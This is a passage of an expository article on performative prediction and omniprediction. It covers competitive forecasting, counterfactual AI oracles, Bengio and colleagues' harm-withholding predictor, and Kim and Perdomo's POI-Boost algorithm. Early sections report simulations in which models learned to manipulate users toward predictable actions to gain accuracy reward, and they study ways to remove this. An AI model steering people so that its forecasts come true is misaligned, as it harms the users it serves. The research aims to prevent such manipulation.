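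Hudson proved that under this zero-sum scoring, with two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium and the forecasts for that action are honest. No other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this. Forecasts for rejected actions may still be wrong, but if one is wrong enough, a rival forecaster can improve its score by getting that action chosen. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more actions can randomise among only the acceptable ones.

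The method also works for long lists of actions. The decision maker splits the list in half, asks for a forecast of the final result if the search continues in each half, keeps the half with the better forecast, and repeats until one action is left. This finds the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons.

The main weakness is the assumption that the forecasters know the same things. Hudson shows that the company can also average the two forecasts if the forecasters are equally informed. But suppose it does this when one forecaster knows nothing and reports 50% for both projects. If the informed forecaster is honest, the company chooses A and the expected payment is zero. If the informed forecaster instead reports 20% for A, the average forecast for A falls to 35%, below B's 37.5%, so the company chooses B. The informed forecaster then expects to earn 0.06, because the rival's forecast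 for B is poor. The assumption is more reasonable for two copies of one AI model, which would know nearly the same things.

Hudson tested the method in the simulation from the previous section, where models learned to steer a user towards predictable actions. In one version, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself. In the other, the model competed against a slightly different version of its own forecast, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. In both, accuracy across all eight actions kept improving, and users gained more than from models trained without competition.

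Another experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than blocking the part of the training signal that rewarded it. Competition against an identical copy did no better than blocking that part of the signal, as expected, since the two methods change the model in nearly the same way. The results show that the incentive works as intended in a toy environment, but not that it would work for a large model with private information about its users.

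### Forecasts of a world in which nobody reads them

Some AI safety researchers have proposed removing the audience's reaction. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and O'Rorke, describes a counterfactual oracle, an AI model that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. A random device occasionally hides an answer, and the model is rewarded for accuracy only on the hidden answers. It can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

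The best forecast under this scheme is b, the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast. The table shows what would happen if people read that forecast, assuming that policy makers take no action against the epidemic without a forecast.

| Event | Forecast if nobody reads it | Probability once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 30% | 30% |
| Run on the bank | 10% | 10% |
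| Jam on the main road | 80% | 32% |
| Threshold epidemic | 100% | 0% |

The forecast for the bank happens to be the safest of its three fixed points. The epidemic forecast is badly wrong about what happens once people read it, but it is a useful warning to policy makers who understand that it describes what would happen without the forecast. The oracle's traffic forecast is less useful to drivers because it doesn't show how busy the main road will be after other drivers have seen the same forecast, which is what they want to know.

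Checking a forecast to within five percentage points takes about 400 comparable events for which the answer was hidden. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, it must make about 40,000 forecasts to get that many. Each hidden answer also leaves someone without a forecast, which may be dangerous if the forecast would have been a warning.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking an AI predictor for probabilities on the assumption that its output is deleted immediately, or that people take some agreed precaution. The condition is part of the question, so nobody has to hide real answers. But if the imagined situation contradicts the model's training data, the probability may be undefined, and any answer could appear valid. The paper also proposes using a separate copy of the model, which cannot change the forecast, to judge whether showing people the answer would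 do harm.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects to the question itself because anyone who asks it and reads the reply knows that the question's assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the reply therefore describes a situation different from the real one.

Bengio and colleagues instead ask their predictor what would happen if a particular forecast were released. For the bank, they would ask for the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes 10%, if it publishes 60%, and so on. Each question has one correct answer, and together the answers give the response function g. Here the action is publishing the forecast, so conditioning on it accounts for the forecast's influence without requiring a fixed point.

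The predictor can also compare the effects of publishing a forecast with those of withholding it. In their design, the system withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted odds of serious harm by more than a set factor. This safeguard depends on predicting well the effects of forecasts that nobody has published yet. Past records may contain little evidence about those effects. For example, the two schools had identical results but would have responded differently to a new forecast.

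## One predictor for many goals

Forecasts for each action can serve people with different goals. The table gives the two-group hospital's survival rates with and without treatment, and the expected squared error of an honest survival forecast in each case.

| Patients | Survival if treated | Squared error | Survival if untreated | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 80% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.24 |
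| High risk | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.21 |

Doctors who want as many patients as possible to survive would treat both groups. An analyst who cared only about accuracy and could choose the treatment would treat the low-risk group and leave the high-risk group untreated, because an outcome with a 30% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. This is the policy that led to ten more deaths in every hundred patients.

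Kim and Perdomo describe this as a conflict between forecasting outcomes and steering them. They express each goal as a loss, a number that the user wants to keep low and that depends on the person, the decision and the outcome y. Squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast, rewards accuracy. A user who wants the event to happen can use the loss 1 − y, which is 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't, regardless of the forecast. A user who wants to prevent the event can use the loss y. Earlier methods in performative prediction fixed one loss before training, so a user with a new goal had to train a new model. Kim and Perdomo asked whether a single predictor could serve all of these goals, even contradictory ones.

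### Omniprediction when forecasts have no effect

A single weather forecast already serves people with different goals. Someone who minds getting wet five times as much as carrying an umbrella should take one when the chance of rain is above 20%, while someone who minds getting wet only twice as much should take one when the chance is above 50%.

A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could serve everyone, but forecasters seldom know them. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues proposed a weaker standard in *Omnipredictors* (2021), defined for a given set of losses and a given set of rival decision rules. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the set, a user who chooses the best action as if the forecast were the true probability does nearly as well as with the best rival rule for that loss.

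They proved that a multicalibrated predictor meets this standard for every loss that is convex in the action and doesn't change abruptly with it. A rival rule may assign different actions to people who receive the same forecast, but multicalibration against that rule means that these actions are almost unrelated to the people's outcomes. Varying the actions therefore brings no benefit, and because the loss is convex, giving everyone in the group the average action would be at least as good. The user already takes the best single action for that forecast.

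Multicalibration is more than an omnipredictor needs. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, proved that it is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction. According to Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, halving the error takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for omniprediction. They also showed how to achieve these rates without randomised forecasts, which can give two identical people different numbers. Defensive forecasting, the method behind K29, can also serve many users. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) cites a proof that it works for any finite set of suitably curved proper scores at once, with total regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

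Using one predictor for many goals relies on the forecast staying accurate whatever the user decides. A patient's chance of survival, for example, depends on the treatment, so one number per patient is not enough to choose a treatment.

### Reading decisions off a model of the response

Let d be a decision, which may be an action or the choice of which forecast to publish, and let g(x, d) be the probability of the event for a person with features x after decision d. Let m(x, d) be a model of g. For a loss ℓ(x, d, y), the model suggests a rule: for each person, choose the d with the lowest value of

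ℓ(x, d, 0) + m(x, d) × [ℓ(x, d, 1) − ℓ(x, d, 0)].

This is the expected loss if the event really had probability m(x, d).

The model is a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss in a chosen set, the suggested rule's real expected loss is within ε of the lowest achieved by any rule in a chosen comparison set. Each rule's loss is measured on the outcomes that rule would produce, so this is performative optimality for every loss at once.

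Suppose a school has such a model, with these invented numbers.

| Attendance | Graduation without tutoring | Graduation with tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 92% |
| Irregular | 60% | 75% |
| Poor | 40% | 70% |

If the school treats using a tutoring place as a tenth as bad as a student failing to graduate, it should tutor everyone whose chance of graduating would rise by more than 10 percentage points with tutoring. These are the students with irregular or poor attendance. If its budget shrinks and it raises that fraction to a fifth, only the students with poor attendance qualify. The school can work out the new rule without new data or a new model.

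The true response g is always a performative omnipredictor, with ε = 0. But g may be too complicated to learn or even to write down, so the practical question is how much of g a model has to capture.

### How an ordinary model can fail

Kim and Perdomo illustrate the difficulty with two kinds of people, x, and two decisions, d, each coded as 1 or −1. The probability of the event is g(x, d) = 1/2 + βxd. With β = 0.3, this is 0.8 when the decision matches the person and 0.2 when it doesn't. For instance, some students might do best in study groups and others with a tutor.

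| Students | Graduation after study group | Graduation after individual tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to groups | 80% | 20% |
| Suited to tutoring | 20% | 80% |

The rule that gives every student the matching support is best for the loss 1 − y, which rewards graduation. A rival rule that gives every student the wrong support is best for the loss y, which would be the sensible goal if the event were dropping out.

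Suppose an analyst assigns support by coin toss and fits a logistic regression to the results,

m(x, d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + bd + c))).

Half of the students of each kind graduate, because half happened to get the right support. Half of the students given each form of support also graduate, for the same reason. Neither x nor d is informative alone, so the best fit is a = b = c = 0, and the model returns 1/2 for every student and every decision.

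This model is calibrated on the trial data, even within each kind of student and each form of support. However, it is useless for choosing between decisions because it always rates them as equally good. A school that relied on it might put everyone in a study group, and 50% would graduate instead of 80%.

Adding a term for the product xd would solve the problem here. But the analyst would have to know it was missing, and a real response may depend on combinations of many features. Kim and Perdomo wanted a guarantee that holds even if nobody knows the form of g.

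### Two conditions and a three-step proof

Kim and Perdomo's solution tests the model's predictions of what would happen under each rule. In a simulated school with the same students, a rule assigns the support, and each student then graduates with probability m(x, d). They require two conditions.

- The rival condition: for every loss in the set and every rival rule, the rule's expected loss in the simulation is within ε of its real expected loss if the school adopted it. Their name for this is performative outcome indistinguishability.
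- The own-rule condition: the same is true of the rule that the model itself suggests for each loss. They call this performative decision outcome indistinguishability.

The names mean that someone who saw only the average losses could barely tell the simulated outcomes from real ones. The logistic model fails the rival condition because 50% of students graduate in its simulation of the matching rule, but 80% would in reality.

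Now take any loss in the set. Let f be the rule that the model suggests for it, and let h be any rival.

1. The real loss of f is at most its simulated loss plus ε, by the own-rule condition.
2. The simulated loss of f is at most the simulated loss of h, because f makes the best possible decision for each person in the simulation.
3. The simulated loss of h is at most its real loss plus ε, by the rival condition.

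Together, these steps show that the real loss of f is at most the real loss of h plus 2ε. The same argument works for every loss, including those that favor pushing outcomes in opposite directions.

The proof uses only half of each condition. The model must not overestimate how well its own rules work or underestimate how well the rival rules work, but it can err in the other direction. It can also be wrong about the probabilities and still suggest the right decisions. If m gave 70% and 30% when the true probabilities were 80% and 20%, both conditions would hold with ε = 0.1. The theorem would then guarantee only a graduation rate within 20 points of the best, even though the suggested rule would be the best one.

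Whether a model counts as a performative omnipredictor depends on which rivals the analyst includes. Suppose the only rivals are "study groups for everyone" and "tutoring for everyone". Both actually lead to a 50% graduation rate, so the logistic model satisfies the rival condition. It also satisfies the own-rule condition if the school breaks ties by giving everyone the same support. It then counts as a performative omnipredictor against these rivals, even though a better rule would have raised graduation to 80%.

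### Audit and update

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm, POI-Boost, builds a model that meets both conditions.

1. Run a trial in which each person gets a decision at random, and record x, d and y.
2. Start with m(x, d) = 1/2 for every person and decision.
3. For each loss, compare the simulated and real expected losses of every rival rule and of the rule that m currently suggests.
4. If a rule has a gap of ε or more, adjust m for the decisions that this rule prescribes, in the direction that narrows the gap, then return to step 3. Stop when there are no such gaps.

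For losses between 0 and 1, each adjustment is ε times the difference the outcome makes to the loss. The table shows the algorithm applied to the example, with ε = 0.1 and the loss 1 − y.

| Update | Rule with a gap | Simulated graduation | Real graduation | New m, right support | New m, wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | Matching | 60% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
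| 3 | Matching | 70% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | Mismatching | 50% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | Mismatching | 40% | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| 6 | Mismatching | 30% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The algorithm recovers g exactly here because the example is small. Usually it stops earlier, with a model that differs from g in ways that can't be detected using any of the losses and rules.

The procedure always stops because every update brings m closer to g. The squared gap between m and g, summed over the k possible decisions and averaged over people, is at most k. Each update reduces it by at least ε², so there are at most k/ε² updates. In the example, the limit is 200, whatever the shape of g.

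The school can use the same trial to estimate the real loss of every rival rule without adopting any of them. For each rule, it adds up the losses of the students whose random assignment happened to agree with the rule, divides by the number of students in the whole trial, and multiplies by k. With two forms of support (k = 2), about half of the assignments agree with any given rule, so doubling those students' contribution gives the right answer on average.

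This is why the number of rival rules has little effect on the data required. For losses between 0 and 1 and k possible decisions, Kim and Perdomo show that 2k² log(2N/δ)/ε² cases are enough to estimate the real losses of N combinations of rule and loss to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. With two decisions, 1,000 rules, ten losses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, that is about 41,000 cases, and with a million rules it is about 63,000. Testing each rule by adopting it would take a separate experiment per rule.

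The model's own rules need more data because they change after every update. The analysis allows for a fresh sample each time, so the total number of cases can grow as 1/ε⁴, and halving ε may take sixteen times as many.

Checking a million rules one by one would also be slow. Kim and Perdomo show that finding a rival with a large gap is an ordinary learning problem called cost-sensitive classification. In this problem, each decision has a cost for each person, and the learner looks for a rule with a low average cost. Such problems are hard in the worst case, but existing software often solves them well. The running time still grows in proportion to the number of losses.

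### Keeping the model small

Repeated updates can make forecasts very slow to compute. When the analyst adjusts m because of a rule that m suggested, the new model has to include that rule. Applying the rule to a student requires the old model's probabilities for all k decisions. If the program looks these up one at a time, it runs the old model k times, and each of those runs calls the model before it k times. After t updates, one forecast could take kᵗ calculations, which is more than a million billion for two decisions and 50 updates.

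Kim and Perdomo avoid this growth by storing the model as a function that returns all k probabilities at once. The function starts with every probability at 1/2 and applies the updates in order. It keeps the current list of probabilities, so each update adds a limited amount of work instead of multiplying it.

The finished model's size is proportional to 1/ε², and it grows only polynomially with the number of decisions and the size of the programs that compute the losses and rival rules. It doesn't depend on how complicated g is, so a small model can support near-optimal decisions even when the true response is too complex to describe.

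### Why multiaccuracy carries over and multicalibration doesn't

Auditing each loss separately is wasteful if users have many goals. Multiaccuracy avoids this for losses that depend only on the decision and the outcome. It considers the group of people to whom a rival rule would give decision d. If the whole group received d, the number of events in it must differ from the number m predicts by only a small fraction of the total population. The analyst checks this for every rival rule and every decision.

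These checks imply the rival condition for all such losses. Among people who receive the same decision, the loss can take only two values, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, so its average depends only on how often the event happens. The analyst needs k checks per rule, however many losses there are.

Multicalibration is harder to translate to forecasts that influence outcomes. Without influence, a single forecast determines the best decision, so it is enough to check calibration among people who share that forecast. With influence, the best decision depends on k probabilities, one for each possible decision, so the direct translation has to check calibration among people who share all k. If the model rounds each probability to one of ten values, there are ten groups to check for a single forecast, 100,000 for five decisions, and ten billion for ten decisions, and most of these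 groups would be empty.

Kim and Perdomo suggest a less demanding check. For each loss, the analyst groups people by which of the k decisions the model suggests, then compares the predicted and real event rates within each group. If the rates match for every loss, the model is decision calibrated, which implies the own-rule condition. A model that is both multiaccurate and decision calibrated is a performative omnipredictor for every loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on the decision and the outcome. The finished model can still be small, but searching for a loss that violates decision calibration may take time exponential in k. Kim and Perdomo left a faster search as an open problem.

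### A model of the response and a forecaster that matches its outcomes

K29 also produces forecasts that tests cannot distinguish from reality, but it guarantees only stability. According to Perdomo, the methods differ because K29 learns forecasts that match the outcomes that follow them, while POI-Boost learns how the outcomes would change under other decisions.

The two proofs differ in step 3. The proof that multicalibration implies stability evaluates the rival on the outcomes that the deployed forecaster produced, while Kim and Perdomo's proof uses the outcomes that the rival would have produced.

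In the earlier example where every forecast is off by one percentage point, forecasts that alternate around 50% pass every continuous test but have a high squared error. An analyst who modelled the effect of publishing 0%, 50% or 100% would know that 0% and 100% are far more accurate. A user with the same model would publish 100% if they wanted the event to happen and 0% if they wanted to prevent it.

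To gain this extra knowledge, the analyst has to publish random forecasts during the trial, including ones that nobody believes, whereas K29 can learn from the outcomes of its own forecasts. But POI-Boost doesn't need a fixed point or a randomised forecaster, because g exists even when no forecast matches its own outcome. Unlike the method of Miller and colleagues, it also doesn't need any assumption about the shape of g.

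Statisticians would call m(x, d) a model of treatment effects. Kim and Perdomo acknowledge that their problem can also be written as a contextual bandit, a standard problem where a learner chooses an action for each person and receives a reward. But a reward combines the outcome with the user's goal, and keeping them separate lets the school change its goal without running another trial.

### Outcomes, decisions and people

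Kim and Perdomo's results cover only events that either happen or don't, though they say that extending them to other outcomes is possible but technically harder. Later work has extended ordinary omniprediction to other kinds of outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers events with several possible results, as do Farina and Perdomo. Lu, Roth and Shi cover numerical outcomes in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025). But all three compare a user with rivals on the same outcomes, so they don't show what would have happened under a rival's decisions. Zheng and Jin allow outcomes of any kind to depend on the decision, but they construct prediction sets for a user whose utility function is already known.

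The number of decisions has to be small because the data requirement grows with its square. With the same 1,000 rules, ten losses and accuracy as before, a trial of three risk labels like Wisconsin's would need about 93,000 cases by Kim and Perdomo's bound. A trial of which whole percentage to publish, from 0% to 100%, would need about 105 million. These are worst-case figures, but the method seems to suit a choice among a few treatments much better than a choice among forecasts.

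Kim and Perdomo's method also requires that decisions not change people's features. It can handle population changes that have other causes. If the share of rural students might double, the analyst can add versions of each loss that give rural students more weight during training. The resulting model works for either population, and the school doesn't have to know which one it has. But this reweighting doesn't help a bank whose applicants rearrange their finances in response to its lending rule.

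The theory also does not cover decisions about one person that affect another. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app whose fastest route becomes congested when many drivers follow it.

In *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), Dwork, Hays and colleagues relax the assumption about features. They study a professional network that predicts which members will connect, where new connections change the features used in later predictions. Their algorithm works for many losses at once, even when both features and outcomes depend on its past forecasts. But it guarantees only a form of stability, and they leave performative omniprediction in this setting to future work. The no-regret algorithms that Farina and Perdomo studied have the same limitation.

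### The need for a trial

The method also works when random assignment makes some decisions rarer than others, as long as every person could have received every decision and the analyst knows the probabilities. It can't evaluate a decision that nobody was allowed to make, such as withholding a treatment that doctors consider essential.

The trial never shows what would have happened to the same person under a different decision. *Orthogonal Causal Calibration* (2024) describes this problem for a doctor who wants to check a predicted treatment effect but sees each patient either treated or untreated. POI-Boost avoids the problem because its audits compare only averages.

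Kim and Perdomo left learning from ordinary records as an open problem, and a good forecast cannot replace a trial. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), the same perfectly calibrated predictor fits two sets of records, although a treatment raises the outcome in one and lowers it in the other. This is possible because the average past treatment also differed between them. A decision maker who makes the wrong assumption about past treatment concludes that a helpful treatment is harmful and withholds it.

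### Harms that no loss expresses

A performative omnipredictor protects people only if someone chooses a loss that reflects their interests. At the two-group hospital, it works as well for the analyst who wants accurate forecasts as it does for the doctors, and it would work just as well for someone who wanted patients to die.

Some harms can't appear in any loss, because a loss depends only on the features, the decision and the recorded outcome. If the hospital's trial recorded only survival, the hospital can't learn from the model that a treatment leaves survivors severely disabled. A school that wants equal graduation rates in two neighbourhoods can't express that goal as a loss for each student, because it depends on the gap between two averages. Dwork and colleagues note that their network can be steered only one decision at a time, so the steering can't account for other useful connections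 that an introduction today may lead to later.

Averaging can hide a harm even when the loss includes it. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee allows an excess loss of 0.1, which could mean the worst possible result for a tenth of the population. The analyst can add a loss that counts only one group, scaled up to give that group's average. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the scaling factor is 20, which multiplies the bound on the number of cases for a single audit by 400.

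Steering can also make forecasts dishonest when the decision is which forecast to publish. In the threshold epidemic, a health agency that wanted only to prevent epidemics could publish 60% every time and be wrong by 60 points each time. If it published whole percentages and added squared error to its loss, it would choose 51%, which also prevents the epidemic but is wrong by 51 points. Policy makers who noticed that the predicted epidemics never came might stop responding, which would make the agency's model of their response out of date.
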